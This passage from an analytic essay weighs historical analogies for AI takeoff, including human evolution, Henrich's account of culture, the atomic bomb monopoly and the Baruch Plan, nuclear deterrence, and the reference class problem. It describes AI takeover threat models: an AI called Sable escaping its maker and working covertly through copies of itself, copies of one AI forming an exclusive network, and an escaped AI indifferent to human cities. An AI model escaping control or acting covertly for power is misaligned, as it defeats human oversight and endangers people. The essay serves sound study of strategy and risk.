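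Christiano's reply weakens the inference from apes to AI a good deal, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that nobody should put much weight on the inference. But the reply establishes only that engineers are looking for useful abilities, which could still arrive in large jumps.

### Credit for culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success differently in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that humans depend on knowledge that earlier generations collected bit by bit, often without understanding why it worked. Without that knowledge, in his view, individuals would not be clever enough to survive in most of the places where humans live.

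One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived there comfortably and made cakes from the spores of a fern called nardoo. The explorers copied them but left out steps that make the plant safe, and Burke and Wills died. The Yandruwandha took in John King, who survived. Henrich also draws on a 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 105 children aged two and a half, and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees scored about equally on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children were much better at learning by watching somebody else.

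On this view, the winner was a network of people who learned from each other, and its size mattered. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Henrich thinks a population of a few thousand was too small to preserve difficult skills. Other researchers suspect Tasmanians had less use for those skills.

Culture could still have produced a sudden jump. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill will last for about 1/(1 − p) generations, which is 10 generations at 90 percent accuracy and 20 at 95 percent. Ngo uses this example, based on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, to show how a slight gain in accuracy could suddenly make culture much more valuable. A reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* replied that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house,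 so the number of skills a species can keep might grow gradually even if each skill has a sharp threshold.

If culture explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, it may have been a one-time gain that AI cannot repeat, because humans already share knowledge. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously, but answers that chimpanzees able to share everything they knew would still never understand linear algebra, so individual brains must matter too. He also thinks humans may have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. People pass on what they know through slow speech and years of school, whereas AIs might copy whole skills directly, and a company could run thousands of copies of its best researcher. He then raises the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little could be worth far more than going from a little to perfect sharing, and the question remains unsettled.

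Control depends largely on who belongs to the network. If AI systems from many companies learn from each other and from people, Henrich's account suggests that they would all benefit. If copies of one company's AI learn mainly from each other, they could form their own network and leave everyone else outside it, as chimpanzees are outside ours.

### A species is not a single actor

Humans took over the planet while competing with and often killing each other. No person or group ever controlled the process or held a decisive strategic advantage over all the rest, but these divisions made little difference to the chimpanzees. The comparison is therefore better evidence that AI systems as a class could displace humans than that one of them would rule.

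Yudkowsky thinks AIs might be less divided than humans. Humans have selfish interests because evolution made each person a separate competitor. The cells of a brain share one set of genes and work together closely, as do the members of an insect colony. Copies of one AI might have the same goals and cooperate in the same way. That is plausible for identical copies, but copies that do different work and keep separate memories could develop different goals. If they do, the rise of humans, in which the many winners quarreled with each other, becomes the better guide.

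### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They attribute human power to intelligence, which they describe as skill at predicting and steering the world. They see no reason for intelligence to stop at the human level, since transistors switch far faster than neurons fire and a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. In the book's central scenario, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and works in secret through many copies of itself.

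In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution to argue that training an AI to behave well does not ensure that it will want what its makers want. Natural selection favored people who had children, yet people invented contraception. This argument concerns what a powerful AI would do, and is not evidence that one AI will become much more powerful than the others.

Several critics have criticized the assumption of a sudden jump. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk, argued that its conclusion depends on a rapid leap in ability, although the book leaves out most of Yudkowsky's older arguments for one. The philosopher William MacAskill also thought the book relied too much on such a leap. He added that evolution is a poor model for AI training because developers can test a system, look inside it and train it again.

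The AI researcher Quintin Pope made a more specific objection in 2023. He argued that for hundreds of millions of years, each animal learned a great deal in its lifetime, but nearly all of it was lost at death because only genes passed to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on what they learned, and they leapt ahead. AI developers have always carried data, code and often trained models from one generation to the next, so a future AI has no comparable loss of learning to overcome. If Pope is right, we can learn little about AI from the human jump, though a machine that redesigns itself could still cause a jump of another kind.

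AI has so far advanced in many steps. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models have kept improving from release to release through 2026, and competing companies have usually matched each other within months. Models became widely useful well before any of them could take over the world. This is much closer to what Christiano predicted than to the picture of a lone program that stays weak and then suddenly becomes powerful.

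Smooth progress on a test does not rule out a later jump in power. The brains of human ancestors grew over millions of years, with no sign that their descendants would land on the moon. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 at the same rate changes society completely.

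The record also provides little evidence about an AI that redesigns itself without help, because people have directed nearly all AI progress so far. A limited version of the feedback Yudkowsky described already exists, though. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding system built on its Gemini models, had made one calculation used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent.

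## The atomic bomb monopoly as the guide

The atomic bomb came from a planned government project, unlike the Industrial Revolution, the spread of farming or the growth of the human brain, which nobody planned. The United States Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942. The project had a goal and a budget, and everyone involved knew it had worked when the first test device exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later, one plane destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb. No other country could have responded with an atomic bomb until after the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

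Of the four comparisons, the atomic bomb monopoly most directly supports the idea that one project could suddenly get far ahead of everybody else. The type of bomb dropped on Nagasaki exploded with the force of about 21,000 tons of TNT, more than the combined load of 2,000 of the heaviest bombers of the day. The bomb is also an exception to Christiano's claim that somebody will build a slightly worse version first. A bomb with too little plutonium hardly explodes at all, so rivals could not keep pace by building bombs that were nearly as good. If AI has such a threshold, the first project to cross it could have years in which nobody can resist it.

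### Dominance or a standoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have turned its monopoly into lasting control. One was to stop rival bomb programs by force or threats. The other was to bargain for a world authority that would own every nuclear weapon and that no nation could veto. People proposed both at the time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a bigger advantage from AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that states with superintelligence will completely dominate states without it, because billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. His example of a smaller lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost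 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner reasons that if AI packs decades of progress into a year or two, a lead of a year or two will be just as decisive. He thinks a few months might be enough in a very fast takeoff.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the AI race and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous weapons in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. He says this approach worked for nuclear weapons, but the dates fit poorly. The United States made one such offer in 1946, while it had a monopoly, and the offer failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Soviet Union helped write, came in 1968, when five countries had the bomb.

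In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, draw a different lesson. They agree that AI could produce overwhelming weapons, but distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example by wrecking their power grids and communications, but could not stop them from using nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize their nuclear weapons.

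Hendrycks and his coauthors think rivals would try to stop a state that was approaching superintelligence. They could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply and cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centers. Each superpower should therefore expect the others to disable any attempt at a monopoly. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They oppose a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, which a commission that advises the US Congress has proposed. Satellites could easily spot the site, missiles could hit it, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Putting the data center underground could make construction take three to five times as long.

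Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles the decades after the monopoly much more than the monopoly itself. Between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union could not stop American bomb production, and the United States left the Soviet project alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence in principle but doubts that it could permanently halt AI progress, and warns of military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

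### A small and unready arsenal

American officials kept the size of the arsenal secret for decades. The table gives the official count from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and a higher count that Gartner compiled in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* for a standard work of historical statistics.

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
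|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs, Department of Energy | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |
| Total explosive power (megatons of TNT) | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 4.19 | 9.53 |
| Bombs, Gartner | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 | 369 |

The two series probably describe the same arsenal at different times of year. From 1946 on, each official figure falls between Gartner's figure for that year and his figure for the year before, as it would if the figures in one series were for June and those in the other for December. Both show a very small arsenal for the first half of the monopoly.

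The United States could not have used even these bombs quickly. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, an official history, the nine bombs of June 1946 were sets of parts. A team of 39 scientists needed more than two days to assemble one. That summer the military used two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll, and the scientists who had assembled them then left the program. For the next six to eight months nobody could put a bomb together. "We were plain bluffing," said Colonel Gilbert Dorland, who was in charge of the stockpile. By the end of 1946 the number of bombers modified to carry atomic bombs had fallen from 46 to 23, and none of them could reach the Soviet Union from American soil.

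In September 1945, Air Force planners asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) gives a later estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take 400, and adds that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947. By the official count, the arsenal passed 123 only in 1949 and 400 in 1951, about two years after the monopoly ended.

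Very few Americans knew how small the stockpile was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints part of a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law on civilian control of atomic energy. McMahon did not know whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Stalin, whose government the United States wanted to impress, was better informed than Congress because Soviet spies had told him that the Americans had few bombs.

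### How the Soviet Union caught up

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash program to build an atomic bomb. His scientists already had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory and spied for the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, had also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one.

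Even with the design, Soviet engineers had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium in a country devastated by the war. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the first Soviet test came 20 months later than the government had planned, but several years earlier than the CIA thought likely. In an earlier book, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spies. Espionage therefore shortened the American monopoly by perhaps two or three years. The remaining delay, which Kokotajlo cites in his case for large leads, came mostly from the need to build factories and obtain materials.

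The Soviet government did not announce the test, but five days later an American weather plane flying east of the Kamchatka Peninsula picked up radioactive dust on its filters, and Truman told the public on 23 September. The Soviet Union did not produce enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of December, so the United States still had far more bombs.

The American lead in the hydrogen bomb was shorter, but its length depends on which tests are compared. The United States set off the first full hydrogen explosion on 1 November 1952, with a force of about 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested a weaker, intermediate design nine months later, in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the American test. The first American device was the size of a building and too large for any plane to carry. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from an aircraft, six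 months before the United States first dropped a hydrogen bomb that way. By then, however, the United States had tested designs small enough to use as weapons. One of its 1954 tests released 15 megatons, more than its entire 1950 arsenal could have released.

### Why the monopoly brought so little control

The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe while it had no atomic bomb. It backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June it cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, although none of them could carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted almost a year, and an airlift kept the city supplied until Stalin gave up.

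American planners did not expect to win a war with the bomb alone. In May 1949, according to Holloway, a military committee concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that followed assumed that Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe despite the bombing, so the planners expected to lose Paris if the United States carried out a threat to bomb Moscow. The allies would hold Britain and North Africa, build up their forces, and eventually fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have pictured the war in much the same way.

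Stalin feared that the Americans would use the bomb to extract concessions, and decided that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. At a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, American officials hoped the Soviets would be more willing to compromise, but found them more stubborn. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin cautious about starting a war and less willing to bargain.

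Such defiance is fairly common. Avey, in *Tempting Fate*, counts sixteen wars between 1945 and 2010 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and nineteen in which neither side did. He argues that a country without the bomb can resist one that has it by keeping its actions too limited to make a nuclear strike worthwhile. A strike may destroy what the attacker wants, anger allies, bring new countries into the war and encourage others to build bombs. A non-nuclear country with a strong military has to be especially careful, because it looks more dangerous. The Berlin blockade fits this argument well, since Stalin put great pressure on the city without attacking the American garrison or shooting down the supply planes.

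Other scholars credit the bomb with more influence. Avey cites research by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, who found that nuclear states usually prevail, and quickly, in crises with opponents that have no nuclear weapons. But Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser consider nuclear weapons good for defense and poor for forcing other states to change course. The monopoly years fit Fuhrmann and Sechser's view better. The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, though it may never have meant to. The United States could not get it to leave Eastern Europe or stop work on its own bomb, and dominating the world would have required a great deal of such coercion.

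### The advocates of preventive war

Some Americans wanted to act before the advantage disappeared. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said in 1950 that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

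The philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous for his pacifism, is the best-known example. Hendrycks and colleagues write that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes, though his usual position was closer to an ultimatum. He wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, and he was prepared for the West to carry out the threat. He expected Stalin to give in, but Stalin's conduct in London and Berlin suggests that he might well have refused.

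Calls for war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned him. Soon afterward the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for similar remarks. Truman said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. His advisers had already rejected preventive war in NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and they doubted it would work. They expected an American surprise attack to do great damage but still leave the Soviet Union able to occupy most of Europe and Asia.

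American intelligence also knew little about where the Soviet bomb plants were, so an attack meant to stop the program might have missed them.

### The Baruch Plan

The gentler of Bostrom's two routes got as far as the United Nations. In early 1946 a panel under Undersecretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, worked out a scheme for international control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority, rather than any country, own all atomic weapons, uranium stocks and plants that could turn uranium into weapons. The authority would spread the plants across countries to keep a balance. The panel did not claim that this would make cheating impossible, but a government that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant, which would give other countries a clear warning and time to respond.

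Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch toughened it by adding punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as other countries accepted the controls. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946, about two weeks before the first bomb test at Bikini.

The Soviet Union replied that all countries should destroy their atomic weapons first, offered no real inspection, and insisted on keeping its veto. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency sees little chance that either side would have compromised. Each proposal put the bigger risk on the other government. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own program and open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet one would have required the Americans to destroy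 theirs and trust Stalin. Anyone planning to offer a follower a share of AI's benefits faces the same difficulty, because a follower who expects to catch up in a few years has little reason to agree to stay behind permanently.

### Did the United States ever have a decisive advantage?

It is doubtful that the United States could have ruled the world while it alone had the atomic bomb, though some people say that it could have and chose not to. It had no decisive strategic advantage in 1946 or 1947, because it had only a few dozen bombs, assembled them slowly and had too few soldiers to hold Western Europe. Its planners still did not think it had such an advantage in 1949. Holloway concludes that in the first five years after the war, neither American nor Soviet planners thought the bomb could win a world war by itself.

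A better argument that the United States missed an opportunity is that it might have built many more bombs. The government cut back plutonium production after the war and took more than a year to settle who would run the program. Once it gave the work priority and the laboratories improved their designs, the stockpile grew thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949. An all-out effort from August 1945 might have produced hundreds of bombs before the first Soviet test, though money would not have been enough, because one of the plutonium reactors was wearing out. Bombs alone also could not have occupied a country the size of the Soviet Union, and the American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to roughly 1.6 million by 1947.

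In a 1988 study of American strategy, the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that officials took the idea of a closing window seriously and that the balance moved sharply in America's favor after the rearmament of the early 1950s. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps a hundred, and Soviet bombers had little chance of getting many through. If the United States ever had something close to a decisive advantage, it was most likely in these few years after its monopoly ended, so a rival's first success does not necessarily end a leader's advantage.

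There is more evidence of real restraint. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Truman believed in September 1946 that the half-dozen or so bombs he had left were "enough to win a war". He still made no explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, and he did not want to use the bomb again. During the Korean War, when American troops were dying and China had no bomb, his government considered using it several times and found that there were few good targets, allies were frightened and the risk of a wider war was high. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of the restraint to a growing moral taboo, while Avey stresses the practical drawbacks. Both probably mattered in Korea, and their effects are hard to separate.

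The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further, arguing that no American president who faced nuclear war has believed dominance was achievable or safe. The think tank is arguing against the current American nuclear buildup, and Truman's 1946 remark is hard to reconcile with such a sweeping claim. But if its account is broadly right, presidents held back largely because they doubted they could win without unbearable losses. A leader whose AI advisers could remove that doubt might behave differently.

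### A rival that already has the bomb

The United States' rivals had no nuclear weapons in 1945, but any country that gets far ahead in AI will face several rivals that do. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks this difference settles most of the question.

Fearon starts with North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to those of South Korea, China or the United States. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power. Today nobody can safely invade North Korea, because it could destroy cities with nuclear weapons even while losing on the battlefield. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which size and skill usually win, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more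 risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may care more about the prize, and so bid higher. AGI could make a country much richer and its army much better without letting it take over a nuclear-armed rival.

To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroys all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon considers both very unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. If the rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each one.

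The defender can also cheaply make the attacker's job harder. It can build decoys, which the analyst Edward Geist thinks could defeat even a superintelligent system's attempts to combine data from many sensors. It can move its weapons according to random choices made in secret, which no amount of intelligence could predict. It can also cut its launch systems off from outside networks. A missile shield would be no more reliable, because a country that feared one could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or send them into harbors by underwater drone. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses.

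Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. He expects that it could locate the quietest submarines, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak up on launchers and disable them, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, no policy makes sense, including racing to build it.

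The strongest reply to Fearon is that, even without a magical weapon, a leader could advance too quickly for the defender to adapt. Decoys, new submarines and secure communications take years to build. If AI lets a leader do decades of military research in two years, the defender may be preparing for the wrong attack. The defender's launchers might also fail together, since one flaw in widely used software could disable hundreds of them. In 2017, before AGI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles and better sensors were already making nuclear forces much easier to destroy.

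Fearon acknowledges that timing matters, and that a one-sided ability to break into military networks could be very powerful in the short run. But the attacker also needs time to build the drones, sensors and interceptors and to train people or robots to use them, all without the defender noticing. The defender needs only a few of its bombs to survive an attack. His argument is therefore persuasive against a lead of months but much weaker against a lead of ten years, which would give the attacker time to build whatever its AI had designed.

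His argument also applies to fewer countries than it may seem to, because only nine have nuclear weapons. The rest depend on allies or on the leader's restraint, and a state with "subnuclear dominance" could control many of them while leaving Russia and China alone. It might also gain power over nuclear states without attacking them, for instance by outgrowing them economically. Finally, nuclear deterrence works on governments because they don't want to lose their cities, and an AI that had escaped human control might not care whether any city survived.

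In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that even if Fearon is right, a mistaken fear of losing their nuclear weapons could lead leaders to attack first.

### Where the bomb is a poor model for AI

An atomic bomb can only destroy, and whoever drops it loses much of what they might have wanted to capture. This helped keep the monopoly from becoming domination, because few disputes justified destroying a city. A powerful AI could steal secrets, shut down a port for a day, design weapons, persuade voters or run factories. Its owner could use it in small ways against small targets, and no single use would look like Hiroshima. The restraint that grew out of horror at the bomb may therefore not carry over to AI.

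Bombs also require materials that other countries can watch for. Uranium mines, reactors and test explosions leave traces, as the filters on the weather plane showed, and the 1946 plan depended on those traces. Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips could be watched in a similar way, since few factories make them and large data centers are hard to hide. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are less hopeful about controls. Military and civilian AI often use the same systems, and satellite images can show a data center but not what its computers are doing. To tell military from civilian uses, an inspector would have to look inside a country's most valuable businesses.

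Finally, several companies in at least two countries are now close to the front in AI, whereas only two governments were seriously building bombs in the late 1940s, with Britain soon becoming the third. Theft would also help a follower more in AI than it did with the bomb. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but it still needed four years and a vast industry to make the plutonium. Someone who stole the weights of a finished AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would need only enough chips to run it. On the other hand, success in AI would not be as visible as a nuclear test, so a government could hold a decisive lead for months before its rivals knew there was anything to steal.

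## First disagreement: which past events are similar enough to count

The Industrial Revolution, the agricultural revolution, the rise of humans and the atomic bomb monopoly all differ from AI, but only some of the differences affect whether a comparison is useful. Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on how to tell which ones matter, and they were already arguing about it three years before their debate on AI takeover.

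### The argument over method

In October 2005 Yudkowsky wrote on a futurist mailing list that nobody could take an outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought the method needed past cases that were nearly interchangeable with the new one. Kahneman's curriculum team had an obvious reference class in other curriculum teams, but AI had none. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, defended a class he had made up for the purpose, which was every case in which somebody predicted an event and said it was unlike anything before it. One could count how often such events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea what the results would be when he chose the class, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead. Hanson replied that detailed forecasts are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

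Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November 2008, in posts they later reprinted. Yudkowsky now described where he thought each method worked.

- If every part of a thing behaves predictably, engineers can calculate how the whole will behave. They plotted the first flight to the Moon this way, without any earlier flights to learn from.
- If people have done much the same job many times, and tend to be too optimistic about it, the record of past jobs is a better guide than the plan.
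- If something is new and the causes behind the old pattern have changed, the record fails too. One can only think through the causes and draw loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided.

Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI was new in this way. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce that doubling, so its pace presumably depends on how fast they think. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he would not expect the next doubling to take as long.

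Yudkowsky did the simplest version of the sum in his 2013 report. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months while humans design them, and the designers then start running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

After three years, computers would be infinitely fast. Yudkowsky did not believe the number, since physical limits would stop the process long before that, but he thought progress would clearly speed up.

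The same report compares this with a famous argument from economics, Hanson's own field. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose, and governments hoped to reduce unemployment by allowing higher inflation. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that the pattern came from a period when the American central bank was holding inflation down. Once the bank stopped, employers and workers came to expect inflation and the pattern shifted. Forecasters therefore need to model what stays the same when policy changes.

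In the 2008 exchange, Hanson estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue, which he called one or two bits of surprise. (An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so one bit corresponds to a probability of a half and two bits to a quarter.) Five months earlier, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he had told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. His estimate was a large concession, because a pattern with up to an even chance of failing gives people good reason to consider arguments that the next case is an exception.

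Hanson denied that he relied on surface resemblances while Yudkowsky looked at deep causes. He argued that everyone reasons with abstractions, which ignore some details to bring out others, and that the right ones depend on the purpose. For example, a hammer's length and head weight matter for working out how hard it hits, while its color and texture matter for deciding whether to hang it on a wall as decoration. For the arrival of machine minds, Hanson preferred the abstractions of growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tried out over decades, and he complained that Yudkowsky had devised his own and tested them on very little.

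Yudkowsky questioned why Hanson had grouped human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together, because he thought they had little in common. Using the word "singularity" for all of them, he wrote, was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there." He thought Hanson was predicting from past cases, as one might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. One could instead make that prediction from what the poison does to nerves and muscles, which would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

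### What each side established

Hanson's defense covers less than it seems to, because economists have tested growth models on economies in which people do the work. They cannot yet test whether brains, humans, farming and industry together predict a fifth event, since none has happened.

Hanson's 1998 paper on economic growth with machine workers treated the machines as cheap extra labor and left out the possibility that they might think faster than people. In December 2008, Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on how many new assumptions a model could take on before it stopped counting as tested. Hanson answered that simple models always combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into one quantity. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky's 2013 report, he added that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that in this case the omissions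 all made the forecast too low.

Hanson's case was stronger when he criticized causal stories. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would either stall or improve explosively, with little in between. Hanson compared this to a company that studies many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them it either loses its million dollars or makes billions, so it calls itself a great investment even if the chance of billions is only 0.1 percent. But very few million-dollar investments have ever paid billions, and new companies always have a coherent story about why theirs will. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google did succeed, so no general law of diminishing returns can rule such growth out. Their success shows that such growth is possible, but it gives no reason to expect it from a particular project.

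Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) showed that the experiments behind the outside view give little support to forecasting from a series of four transitions. For example, a student who planned to finish each of the last three assignments about ten days before the deadline, but finished each only a day or two before it, will probably do the same next time. Researchers have many such cases, and the next case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. No comparable set of cases supports the step from farming to AI. Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, that the real issue is how well grounded the abstractions are, and that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection.

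By then the two men agreed more than they seemed to. Both thought that a forecast about AI depends on choosing the right concepts, and neither could show that he had chosen them. Yudkowsky's concepts are especially hard to check, because nobody knows how to measure a general ability to search for good designs, whereas economists can at least measure output.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers have discussed the problem behind this disagreement since the nineteenth century. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a man of 50 will live to 61. In its records, using invented numbers, 93 percent of men his age do, as do 85 percent of those who smoke and 97 percent of those who run regularly. This man smokes and runs, and the insurer has too few records of men who do both to calculate a rate for them. All three percentages are correct, but the insurer can't tell from its records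 which one applies to him.

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main theories of probability have a version of this problem, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Many people have thought it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. In Hájek's view, a probability is always relative to some description of the case, so the man has no one true chance of survival. The insurer still has to decide which description to act on.

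The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended estimating an event's probability from the narrowest class of similar events with reliable statistics. This is sensible advice for an insurer, but it helps little with AI because the narrowest class, machines that can do most human work, has no past members. Wider classes do include past events, but each leaves out a feature that somebody thinks is crucial.

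*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing which cases to compare for someone who estimates many individual probabilities at once, though they cannot solve it for a single individual. An insurer with a million customers can find out which way of grouping them best predicted deaths. Someone forecasting the AI transition has only one case to predict, and will learn the outcome too late to use it in choosing a comparison.

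With so few cases, the rule for choosing them largely determines the forecast. Hanson looks for sudden increases in growth, so he includes farming and industry but leaves out the atomic bomb, which did not make the economy grow faster. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would look for changes in how designs come about, which leaves only the beginning of life and the human mind. Someone who looked for weapons that only one state possessed would include the bomb, and also Greek fire, a burning liquid that the Byzantine Empire used at sea from the seventh century. The Byzantines guarded the recipe so well that historians still don't know it, yet their empire shrank. In 2010, Yudkowsky was replying to a commenter who grouped AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world and said that no such belief had ever come true.

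Yudkowsky pointed out that each of these people will be able to say afterward that their comparison was right, if the outcome fits it. If one AI takes over, they can say the transition was like the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they can say it was like the start of farming, and if nothing happens, they can say the forecasts were like a failed prophecy. He took it as a warning sign when each person thinks a different class of past events is obviously the right one.

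Yudkowsky had made the same point in an imaginary dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). Plato argues that because waking follows sleep, life must follow death. A skeptic asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns down and stays out. Plato answers that if people may argue about which class a case belongs to, every manager of a late software project will say that his belongs with the projects that finished on time. The reply is good, although Yudkowsky gives it to the character who is wrong. People who are free to choose the class can dismiss unwelcome forecasts, but a strict rule against choosing would force them to accept silly comparisons. The skeptic proposes arguing about causes, because then the two sides can at least look for evidence that would settle the matter.

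### Dropping the label

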